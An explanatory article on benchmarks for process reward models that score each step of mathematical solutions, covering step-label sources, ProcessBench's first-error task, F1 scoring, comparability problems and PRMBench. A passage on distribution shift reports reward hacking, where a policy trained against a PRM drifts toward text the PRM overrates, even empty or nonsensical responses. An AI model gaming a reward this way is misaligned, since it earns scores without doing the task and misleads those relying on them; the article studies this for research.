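# Benchmarks for process reward models: step-level error detection, full-trajectory evaluation and the limits of ProcessBench

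## What a process reward model is and what a test of one can measure

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution written by a language model. PRMs come mostly from work on mathematics. Language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and an early error can invalidate the steps that follow. Checking only the final answer can show that a solution is wrong but not where the error occurred, and it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A good PRM should find the faulty step in both cases, and several benchmarks have been built since late 2024 to measure how well existing PRMs do this.

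The language model that writes the solutions is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. One complete solution is a *trajectory*. What counts as a *step* depends partly on layout. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained their policy to put each step on a new line. Other models tend to separate steps with blank lines, but inconsistently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions split the reasoning into logically incomplete fragments while others put several deductions in one paragraph, so they had a language model redraw the boundaries before anyone judged the steps.

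Take a small problem. A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? Suppose the policy writes:

1. The baker has 7 × 12 = 74 rolls.
2. After the sale, 74 − 30 = 44 rolls remain.
3. The answer is 44.

Seven twelves are 84, so the right answer is 54, and the trouble starts in step 1.

An *outcome reward model* gives this whole solution one score, usually an estimate of whether the final answer is right. A PRM gives it three scores. In the notation of Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, the PRM predicts a label at every step $j$ from the question $q$ and the steps up to that point:

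$$\hat y_j = \mathrm{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_j)$$

A PRM is often an ordinary language model trained to put a plus or minus sign after each step. If $l_+$ and $l_-$ are its raw scores for the two signs, the step's score is $e^{l_+}/(e^{l_+}+e^{l_-})$, a number between 0 and 1. Other PRMs replace the layer that predicts words with a small one that outputs a number directly.

Step scores are attractive because they solve the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning by marking where a solution goes wrong. A reward model trained only on outcomes has to infer the location of the error. Lightman and colleagues point out that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one "wrong" gives the model very little information.

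A *critic model* does a similar job. It is a general language model prompted to check a solution and explain in words where it goes wrong. The distinction between critic models and PRMs has become less sharp. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "generative" PRMs that write a critique and then turn it into a score.

Developers use PRM scores in three ways. In best-of-N sampling, they sample several solutions to a problem and keep the one that the PRM rates highest. In guided search, the PRM scores partial solutions and the policy extends only the promising ones. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, so the policy gets feedback after every step instead of only at the end.

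### Where the step labels come from

Training a PRM requires solutions with labelled steps. The two best-known sources of these labels are human judgement and a sampling procedure called Monte Carlo labelling.

The standard human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, and in the main phase labellers stopped at the first negative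 step.

The team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these must contain an error the PRM had missed. As a result, only 14.2 per cent of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, but 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps are correct, because a failed solution usually has several correct steps before the wrong one. A PRM that marked every step correct would be right nearly three-quarters of the time. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute PRMs' tendency to rate plausible mistakes too highly partly to this imbalance.

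Human labels cost a great deal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without them by defining the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimating that potential by sampling. Their procedure cuts a solution off after the step in question and has a language model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. It then compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known correct answer $a^*$. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that get there:

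$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions without anyone checking the steps. The problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

In the baker example, a human labeller marks step 1 negative because 7 × 12 is 84, not 74. For the Monte Carlo label, suppose the completer continues from step 1 eight times. Three continuations keep the 74 and reach 44. The other five correct the product to 84 and reach the right answer, 54. The soft label is therefore 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1, which marks the wrong step as correct.

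A correct step can also be labelled wrong. If step 1 had read "7 × 12 = 7 × 10 + 7 × 2", a human would have approved it, but a weak completer that lost the 14 in all eight continuations would have given it a 0. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes Monte Carlo labelling errors to these two mechanisms, later self-correction and later failure. Its underlying objection is that the same step can get different labels from different completers. For example, a completer that never checks its arithmetic would have given "7 × 12 = 74" a 0.

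Sampling more continuations can make hard labels less accurate. Suppose a completer recovers from some wrong step one time in ten. The chance that at least one of $N$ continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.9^N$, or 34 per cent for four continuations, 57 per cent for eight and 97 per cent for thirty-two. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations matched the human labels 86 per cent of the time. Agreement fell as $N$ grew further, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

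The 86 per cent figure seems to come from a favourable case. Xie and colleagues compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set, where the problems are harder and many of the solutions were chosen to mislead, and found agreement on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, increasing the completer's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised agreement only from 61 to 63 per cent. A stronger model reaches the right answer more often after a correct step, which makes the labels more accurate, but it also does so more often after a wrong step, which makes them less accurate.

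Some developers use one kind of label to check another. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, started with 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, asked a large language model to judge the same steps, and kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step. This left about 40 per cent. Developers can also label steps automatically without sampling continuations. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues includes a method that takes step labels from formal verification tools such as Isabelle, which check whether a deduction holds rather than whether it leads to a correct answer.

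### Validity and utility

It would be a mistake to treat all of this disagreement as noise. The two methods estimate different quantities. *Validity* is whether a step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. *Utility* is how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. For a policy $\pi$ it can be written as a probability:

$$U_\pi(s_t) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_t, \pi)$$

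This formula depends on the policy, but the definition of validity does not. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, treats validity and value as separate criteria that a step can meet or fail independently. In the baker's problem, a remark that 84 is an even number would be valid but useless. "7 × 12 = 74" is invalid but does little harm if the policy checks its work. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), distinguishes correctness of the steps already taken from value, which concerns future success, and describes the two as potentially orthogonal.

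Monte Carlo labels estimate a step's utility for the completer that produced them, which may not be the policy that the PRM later scores. Human labels in the style of PRM800K mainly estimate validity. A positive label also requires progress, but counting neutral steps as acceptable brings the labels close to a pure measure of validity.

Even validity is hard to define after the first mistake. Step 2 of the baker's solution subtracts 30 from 74 correctly, but 74 is the wrong number, so it is unclear whether the step is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labelling the solution so far instead of single steps. Everything from the first error onwards then counts as erroneous. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues avoid it in *ProcessBench* by asking only for the earliest error.

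Researchers disagree about which quantity a PRM should estimate. Wang and colleagues defend utility, arguing that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can still lead to one is good. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model which predicts future success is a *value model*, not a PRM, and that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels confuses the two. Utility is a reasonable target for a search procedure that must decide which partial solution to extend, but not for someone checking whether a proof can be trusted, because a step can be false even if the policy often recovers from it. There are also hybrids. A method by Setlur and colleagues, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds to the Monte Carlo reward a term for how much a step improves a second policy's chance of success compared with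 the step before.

Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers commonly train a PRM on one quantity and test it on the other, and that in recent work they seldom specify which of the two the PRM targets. A low score on a test of validity can therefore mean either that the PRM is poor or that it learned to predict something else.

### Two families of test

One family of tests measures how well a PRM's scores match labels on a fixed set of solutions. Benchmark builders collect problems, have various models write solutions, and label the steps or the errors. Every PRM then scores the same solutions. These tests are easy to repeat, and they show where in a solution a PRM fails. With careful human labels, they measure validity fairly directly.

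The other family is full-trajectory evaluation, which judges a PRM by the results of using its scores for whole solutions to select a policy's solutions, steer the policy or train it. Lightman and colleagues ran a best-of-N test of this kind, in which they took the solution their PRM ranked highest out of many for each problem and checked its final answer. This is close to what a developer wants from a PRM, but the result also depends on the model that writes the solutions and the rule that combines step scores into one score. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built a fixed-text benchmark partly because the choice of model affects best-of-N results so heavily. And since the check usually covers only the final answer, a PRM is not penalized for approving bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can inflate a PRM's results, and they recommend running both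 kinds of test.

Agrawal and colleagues go further and argue that the effect on selection, search and training is what should decide a PRM's quality. One of their reasons is that errors which look alike in a count of correct labels can have unequal costs in use. They work through a simple case in which a reward model approves or rejects whole solutions, and the system samples a very large number and returns one of the approved ones. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the reward model approves. If it never rejects a correct solution, the chance that the returned one is correct tends to

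$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.2 this is 83 per cent, and further sampling does not raise it. If a reward model rejects many correct solutions but never approves a wrong one, the system only needs more samples. Real PRMs make both errors, however, and wrongful rejections then also lower the ceiling. If the reward model in the example also rejected 40 per cent of the correct solutions, the ceiling would drop to 75 per cent. Still, two PRMs with equal accuracy on fixed text can clearly differ in how useful they are to a system that relies on them.

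### Four ways the text can change

A test on fixed text supports conclusions about similar text. In use, a PRM often scores text of a different kind, which machine learning researchers call *distribution shift*.

The solutions a PRM scores may come from a different policy than the solutions it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues gave one number puzzle to several models and found that GPT-4o tended to analyse and calculate, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model tried out cases in a short, mostly wrong chain. A PRM that has learned from one of these styles may misjudge the others. Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their labels was better at choosing among solutions by LLaMA models than one trained on PRM800K. They suspected this effect because GPT-4 had written the PRM800K solutions, but their dataset was also four times larger, so the comparison does not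 isolate the cause.

The problems may be harder than those in the training data. PRM800K covers MATH, and Math-Shepherd covers MATH and GSM8K, but developers want to apply PRMs to olympiad problems and beyond. Harder problems involve unfamiliar methods and more steps. Their step labels are also less certain, because the people judging the steps begin to struggle with the mathematics.

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, many models have produced a *long chain of thought*, reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes exploration, checking and self-correction. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing measures do not suit such text. For example, a model may write "7 × 12 = 74", add "wait, that is wrong", and continue correctly. The first line is still an error, but a rule that marks every step after the first error as wrong would reject a sound solution.

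Finally, optimising against a PRM's scores can change the kind of text it has to score. This shift comes from using the PRM, whereas a new policy, a harder problem or a longer format can appear whether or not anyone uses it. Training rewards whatever the PRM rates highly, including its mistakes, so the policy drifts towards text that the PRM overrates. Best-of-N selection has a milder version of the same effect, because the highest of many scores is more likely than a typical one to be an overestimate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a policy can learn to output empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM still scores highly. A benchmark of ordinary attempts at mathematics problems is unlikely to include such responses. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes more generally that existing step-level evaluations do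 not directly examine how a fixed PRM behaves once text is optimised against its score.

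## ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 written solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts have marked the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group released it in December 2024 and presented the paper at ACL in July 2025. A model is given a problem and a complete solution, and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Earlier human-labelled data offered little material for such a test. Only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test set are suitable, all generated by the same policy. The rest stop at the first error, which gives away its position.

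### Building the cases

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The team used only the eight stronger models for the olympiad problems. None of the twelve is a reasoning model that produces a long chain of thought.

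The team then redrew the step boundaries by replacing every line break with a space and asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the wording. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5 per cent of solutions, and the team removed any solution whose final answer changed. The resulting steps are more uniform than the originals, but their boundaries depend on how Qwen divides a solution. A PRM trained on one-line steps, as in PRM800K, has to score longer units here.

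The team then balanced the sample by final answer, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three collections. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, who had passed an examination and a tutorial, looked for the first error in each solution. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem, so the team gave them the reference solution and answer but told them to still check the model's own steps. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same result, and it dropped the solution if five were not enough. The team discarded about 30 per cent of solutions during annotation.

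The remaining solutions are short, averaging about 5 steps on GSM8K and almost 9 on OlympiadBench, where only 9 per cent have 15 or more steps. Many of the errors occur in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and slightly later on the olympiad problems.

One case from MATH asks for the integer $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Qwen2-7B-Instruct reasoned as follows, with the steps numbered from 0 as in the dataset:

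- Step 0: the cosine function repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The label is 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), while cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The right answer is 152, but this solution leads to 28. When QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, checked the solution, it tested the false identity at 30°, found that cos 150° is negative while cos 30° is positive, and correctly identified step 2.

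The annotators' instructions covered four kinds of error: wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They could also use their own judgement, and they did not record which kind of error they had found.

### The first-error task and balanced F1

For a solution with steps $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, the model under test outputs an index $i$ from $-1$ to $n-1$, where $-1$ means that every step is correct. A critic model writes its critique and ends with the index. A PRM produces a score $r_t$ for each step instead, so the tester usually picks a threshold $\tau$ and takes the first step that falls below it:

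$$\hat\imath = \min\{t : r_t < \tau\}, \quad\text{or } -1 \text{ if no step does}$$

Let $A_{\text{err}}$ be the share of erroneous solutions for which the model names exactly the labelled step, and $A_{\text{cor}}$ the share of correct solutions for which it answers $-1$. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{cor}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{cor}}}$$

Zheng and colleagues use F1 to mean the harmonic mean of the percentage of errors a model locates and the percentage of correct solutions it passes, rather than the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that locates 60 per cent of the errors and passes 90 per cent of the correct solutions gets 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72. A model that passes everything gets 0 because it locates no errors, whereas a plain average would give it 50. A model that reports an error in every solution also gets 0 because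 it passes no correct solutions.

A critic can score poorly on ProcessBench by missing most errors or by rejecting nearly all correct solutions. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5 per cent of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32 per cent of the errors but accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 1.6.

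Models with similar scores can behave very differently. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o scored 53.5 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 52.2, but GPT-4o located more of the errors and rejected about a third of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected only 9 per cent. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer filtering solutions. $A_{\text{err}}$ also doesn't measure how many bad solutions would get through the filter, because a model that notices an error but places it in a neighbouring step gets no credit, even though it would have rejected the solution.

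The main score is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores on the four subsets, so GSM8K, with 400 cases, counts as much as each 1,000-case subset.

### The first results

In late 2024 PRMs did poorly, and most of them did much worse on the olympiad problems than on the easier ones.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
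| Skywork 7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM800K-trained 7B | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM800K model themselves, after removing every training problem that also appears in ProcessBench. It beat the best publicly available PRM at the time by 14 points, which they took as evidence against Monte Carlo labelling. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the PRMs differ in their base models and training problems as well as their labels.

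Their other main finding is that critic models outperform PRMs, but the critics that won were much larger than the PRMs or were reasoning models. At equal size, the PRM did better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a critic, while the PRM that the team made by fine-tuning that same model on PRM800K scored 56.5. Critics also read the whole solution before they answer, whereas a standard PRM scores each step from the text up to that point. In the cosine example, a critic can see the solution arrive at cos 28°, check that value against cos 208°, and work backwards to the bad identity.

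### Where scores stand in 2026

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) tested four commercial models as critics. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9, Claude Fable 5.1 84.7, Claude Opus 5 84.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.8. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 74.3 before any training as a verifier, higher than QwQ-32B-Preview's 2024 result. Reinforcement learning on PRM800K's labels raised its score to 83.0. The trained verifier is a generative PRM because it reasons in writing before it labels each step.

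PRMs that output only a number have also improved. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on step labels, at 78.3. The best model in that comparison trained only on final outcomes reached 44.9. Among other generative PRMs, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for its 14-billion-parameter GPRM model and 74.3 for the earlier GenPRM-7B. Neither model shows the steep drop on olympiad problems seen in the 2024 results. GPRM scores 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH.

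ProcessBench still separates weak PRMs from good ones, but it no longer separates the strongest models from each other. The three Claude models lie within 0.4 points of each other, and sampling error alone would give a model that is right on 85 per cent of both the erroneous and the correct cases a standard error of about 0.7 points on its average. The small trained verifier is only about two points from the Claude models. On the 200 proofs of LeanPRM-Bench, a newer test that counts a proof only if the model labels every step correctly, the same verifier gets 60.3 per cent and the commercial models get 72 to 80. The verifier also falls behind them on Hard2Verify's newer proofs.

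In 2024, o1-mini scored 87.9, which is higher than any of the 2026 scores above, although the newer models are far better at mathematics. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, since Zheng and colleagues asked only for the index of the first wrong step, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step. But the gap also suggests that the strongest models' remaining errors on ProcessBench come less from weak mathematics than from disagreeing with its annotators about what counts as a mistake.

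Other results in *LeanPRM* also suggest that a lower ProcessBench score does not always mean a worse checker of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a second verifier from the same base model, with the same method and number of updates, on proofs whose step labels come from Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically. This verifier did much better than the PRM800K one on LeanPRM-Bench (74.7 against 60.3), as might be expected from its training data, and also when grading proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (66.4 against 57.0). On ProcessBench it scored only 74.9, 8 points lower than the PRM800K verifier. The team notes that its labels can treat a true but poorly justified step as wrong, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A stricter verifier will therefore reject some solutions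 that ProcessBench's annotators accepted, though it is unclear how much of the 8-point gap this explains.

### Right answers with wrong steps

One of ProcessBench's most useful findings is that solutions with a right final answer, which an answer key would accept, can still contain an error, and do so more often on harder problems. ProcessBench sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so it could count how many in the first group contain an error. The share is 3.5 per cent on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. It rose with difficulty for every generator, and no single model stood out.

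Across the four subsets, 521 of the 2,221 erroneous solutions reach the right answer. A reward model that predicts only whether the final answer is right should score all 521 as correct. Zheng and colleagues see these cases as showing a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, because it would reinforce the faulty steps along with the good ones. The cases are also a problem for Monte Carlo labeling, which uses reaching the right answer as evidence that the earlier steps were sound.

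The percentages describe Qwen and Llama models from 2024, so they should not be read as rates for current models. They also exclude solutions on which the annotators could not agree, and they depend on how strict the annotators were. For example, an olympiad solution can reach the right number by guessing a pattern from small cases, and whether that is an error or an incomplete argument depends on what the problem asks for.

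### What stopping at the first error leaves out

Zheng and colleagues ignore everything after the first error because, as in the baker's problem, a later step can reason correctly from a wrong value. In the cosine example, step 3 is a true statement about a quantity that should not have appeared. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* adopts the convention for the same reason. The convention also reduces annotators' work, because they can stop once they find an error.

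Because ProcessBench scores only the first wrong step, a model's judgement of later steps doesn't affect its result. A solution may contain a second, unrelated mistake that a good checker should report, but a PRM that misses it gets the same credit as one that catches it. So does a PRM that rejects every step after the first error, whether or not the step is correct.

Recovery from a mistake also goes unmeasured. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a PRM around the possibility of repair. Their model tracks the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning after step $t$ contains no unresolved error. At each step it estimates a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that the step fixes an earlier one. The two combine as

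$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose a solution contains the error "7 × 12 = 74", which lowers $p$, the probability that the reasoning is currently correct, to 0.05. The next step corrects the product to 84. With a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p$ rises to about 0.90. A first-error label records only the mistake, so a PRM gets no credit on ProcessBench for recognizing the correction. This matters much more for long chains of thought than it did for the short solutions of 2024. Gan and colleagues' model scores below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench but outperforms it when the scores guide search and training.

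Balanced F1 also discards most of the information in a PRM's scores. Take two PRMs that score the four steps of the cosine solution as follows, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| PRM B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

Both PRMs mark step 2 as the first error and get full credit. PRM A scores the step as almost certainly wrong, while PRM B scores it only slightly below the correct steps before it and then gives its highest score to a step that builds on the mistake. A system that ranks full or partial solutions uses these step scores directly, which is one reason ProcessBench results only loosely predict best-of-N performance.

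*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* tries to recover some of this information by measuring how far apart a PRM's scores for correct and incorrect steps are. ProcessBench's labels were not made for this purpose, so the paper has to count every step after the first error as incorrect. It acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning unfolds and that it makes the two groups of scores overlap.

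### Why published scores are hard to compare

A PRM's ProcessBench score depends on the procedure used to turn its output into a step index, and papers use different procedures. Suppose a PRM gives steps 0 to 3 of the cosine solution the scores 0.92, 0.88, 0.35 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.5 correctly selects step 2 as the first error, a threshold of 0.9 selects step 1, and a threshold of 0.3 finds no error.

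For PRMs that output a scalar score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset and applied it to all four subsets. Nikulkov also tunes on GSM8K, and chooses the method of scoring a step there too, separately for each model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tunes on the MATH subset instead, and only for PRMs that output scores on an arbitrary scale; the others keep their own yes-or-no predictions. Gan and colleagues fix the threshold at 0.5. Tuning on a subset uses its test labels to choose a setting, so the result on that subset is somewhat inflated, and which subset this affects depends on the paper.

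Zheng and colleagues also report results for the Skywork PRMs with the best threshold for each subset, which gives an estimate of how much the choice of threshold matters. The 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 rises from 42.1 to about 43.9. The change is largest on OlympiadBench, where the threshold chosen on GSM8K passes only 31.9 per cent of the correct solutions and the best one passes 48.1 per cent. The PRM apparently gives lower scores to correct steps when the problem is hard, so a threshold that suits grade-school arithmetic is too strict for olympiad problems. Even with the best threshold, its F1 on OlympiadBench is only 27.1, so the choice of threshold does not account for the PRM's weakness.

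A tester can also do without a threshold. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* treats the step scores as probabilities and computes how likely each position is to be the first error:

$$p(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t, \qquad p(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t} r_t$$

For the scores above, a first error at step 2 has probability 0.53 and no error has probability 0.17, so picking the most likely option gives the right answer. But if a PRM scores all four steps at 0.6, the two rules disagree. The solution passes a threshold of 0.5, while the likelihood rule marks step 0 as the first error, because an error there has probability 0.4 and no error only 0.13.

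The way a PRM computes a step's score in the first place can matter even more, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, show for *implicit* PRMs. An implicit PRM is a language model trained on the outcomes of whole solutions, without step labels. Its reward for a piece of text depends on how much more probable the text is under the trained model $\pi_\phi$ than under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training began:

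$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i=a}^{b} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is a token, $s_i$ is everything before it, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the last token of the step. Earlier work started the sum at the beginning of the solution, so that each score covers the whole prefix. Gao and colleagues start it at the first token of the current step. Nothing about the trained model changes, but its F1 does:

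| Model (all built on Qwen3-0.6B) | Scoring the prefix | Scoring only the step |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | 32.1 | 39.1 |
| DPO-RM | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |

A seven-point difference is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a better training method. It even reverses the order of the two older models. Scoring only the step probably helps because a late mistake in a good solution no longer has to outweigh the credit from all the earlier steps. Gao and colleagues' model ranks first either way, so their main claim still holds, but their 39.1 is not comparable with another paper's score for a whole prefix.

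Critic models' scores also depend on how their answers are collected. Zheng and colleagues ran the open-weight critics eight times per case and took the majority answer, which gave QwQ-32B-Preview its average of 71.5. With a single answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, its average is 49.1, more than 22 points lower, which would put it below the PRM800K-trained PRM. The difference is less than 3 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does better without the vote. GPT-4o and o1-mini each had one attempt, so the 2024 ranking mixes single answers with votes.

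Zhang, Jiao and colleagues let their PRM read the steps after the one it is judging, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. In their analysis, a version without the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6 per cent of cases, and adding them cut this to 15.7 per cent. Reading later steps is legitimate on ProcessBench because every solution is complete. During search, the system would have to generate those steps before this PRM could score anything. Its score of 75.8 is therefore for a somewhat different task from that of a PRM that reads only the prefix.

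Small differences between scores from separate papers therefore mean little. Comparisons within one paper are safer if every model is evaluated the same way. The separate accuracies on erroneous and correct solutions are more informative than the F1 alone.

### How reliable the labels are

Requiring three annotators to agree screens out careless labels, and the agreement rates show how hard the labelling was. For GSM8K solutions labelled as erroneous, the first three annotators agreed 66.7 per cent of the time. For Omni-MATH, they agreed 47.8 per cent of the time, and 26.6 per cent of the erroneous solutions needed all five annotators, so two of the five disagreed with the label the dataset treats as true. Agreement on correct solutions was much higher, ranging from 80.1 per cent on Omni-MATH to 95.9 per cent on GSM8K, partly because annotators who think a solution is wrong must also pick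 the same step to count as agreeing.

These figures imply that about 79 per cent of the individual votes on erroneous Omni-MATH solutions matched the final label. That is a generous estimate of one expert's accuracy, since the votes decided the label and the most disputed solutions were removed. On the same subset, o1-mini located 74.8 per cent of the errors. Models that score in this range are not far from the annotators' level of agreement with one another, and some of their "mistakes" may be cases where an expert would have agreed with the model. Zheng and colleagues say that some of the labelled error locations may be wrong, particularly for the olympiad problems.

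The reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers did not have, may have introduced a subtler bias. An annotator who has just read the standard proof may be quicker to object to an unusual but valid step, or may overlook a gap because they already know how the reference solution fills it. Even so, the reference solutions probably improved the labels, given how much the annotators struggled without them.

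The team also dropped solutions in which the annotators found no error but the final answer disagreed with the reference. These made up fewer than 1 per cent of cases, mostly olympiad problems. In some, the annotators must have missed an error, and in others the reference answer may have been wrong. Removing them was sensible, but if a wrong reference answer led annotators to "find" an error in a correct solution, that solution would still be in the data.

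The larger concern is the 30 per cent of solutions that were dropped because annotators disagreed. To end up with 3,400 cases, the team must have had roughly 4,900 solutions annotated and discarded about 1,450. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve the hardest problems, which would make the remaining set easier than the collections it came from. Dropping them probably also removed a particular type of error. Annotators can easily agree on a false identity such as cos θ = cos(180° − θ) once one of them has spotted it. They are more likely to disagree about where the error lies, or whether there is one at all, when an argument skips a case or rests on a plausible but unproved lemma. Such gaps are common in difficult proofs, and a PRM can score well on ProcessBench without being tested on many of them.

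## PRMBench: labelling every step and the type of error

Unlike ProcessBench, PRMBench labels every step of a solution and records the type of error. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. The solutions are sorted into nine categories, eight of which each test for one kind of flaw. GPT-4o inserted these flaws into correct solutions.

### How GPT-4o plants a flaw

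PRMBench's flawed solutions are altered versions of PRM800K solutions in which the human labellers found no mistake. The team gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one kind of flaw, and asked for a version of the solution that looks plausible but is wrong. GPT-4o could alter steps, add steps or change the problem itself. It also listed the steps that were now wrong, and this list supplies the labels. The ninth category contains only alternative correct solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview.

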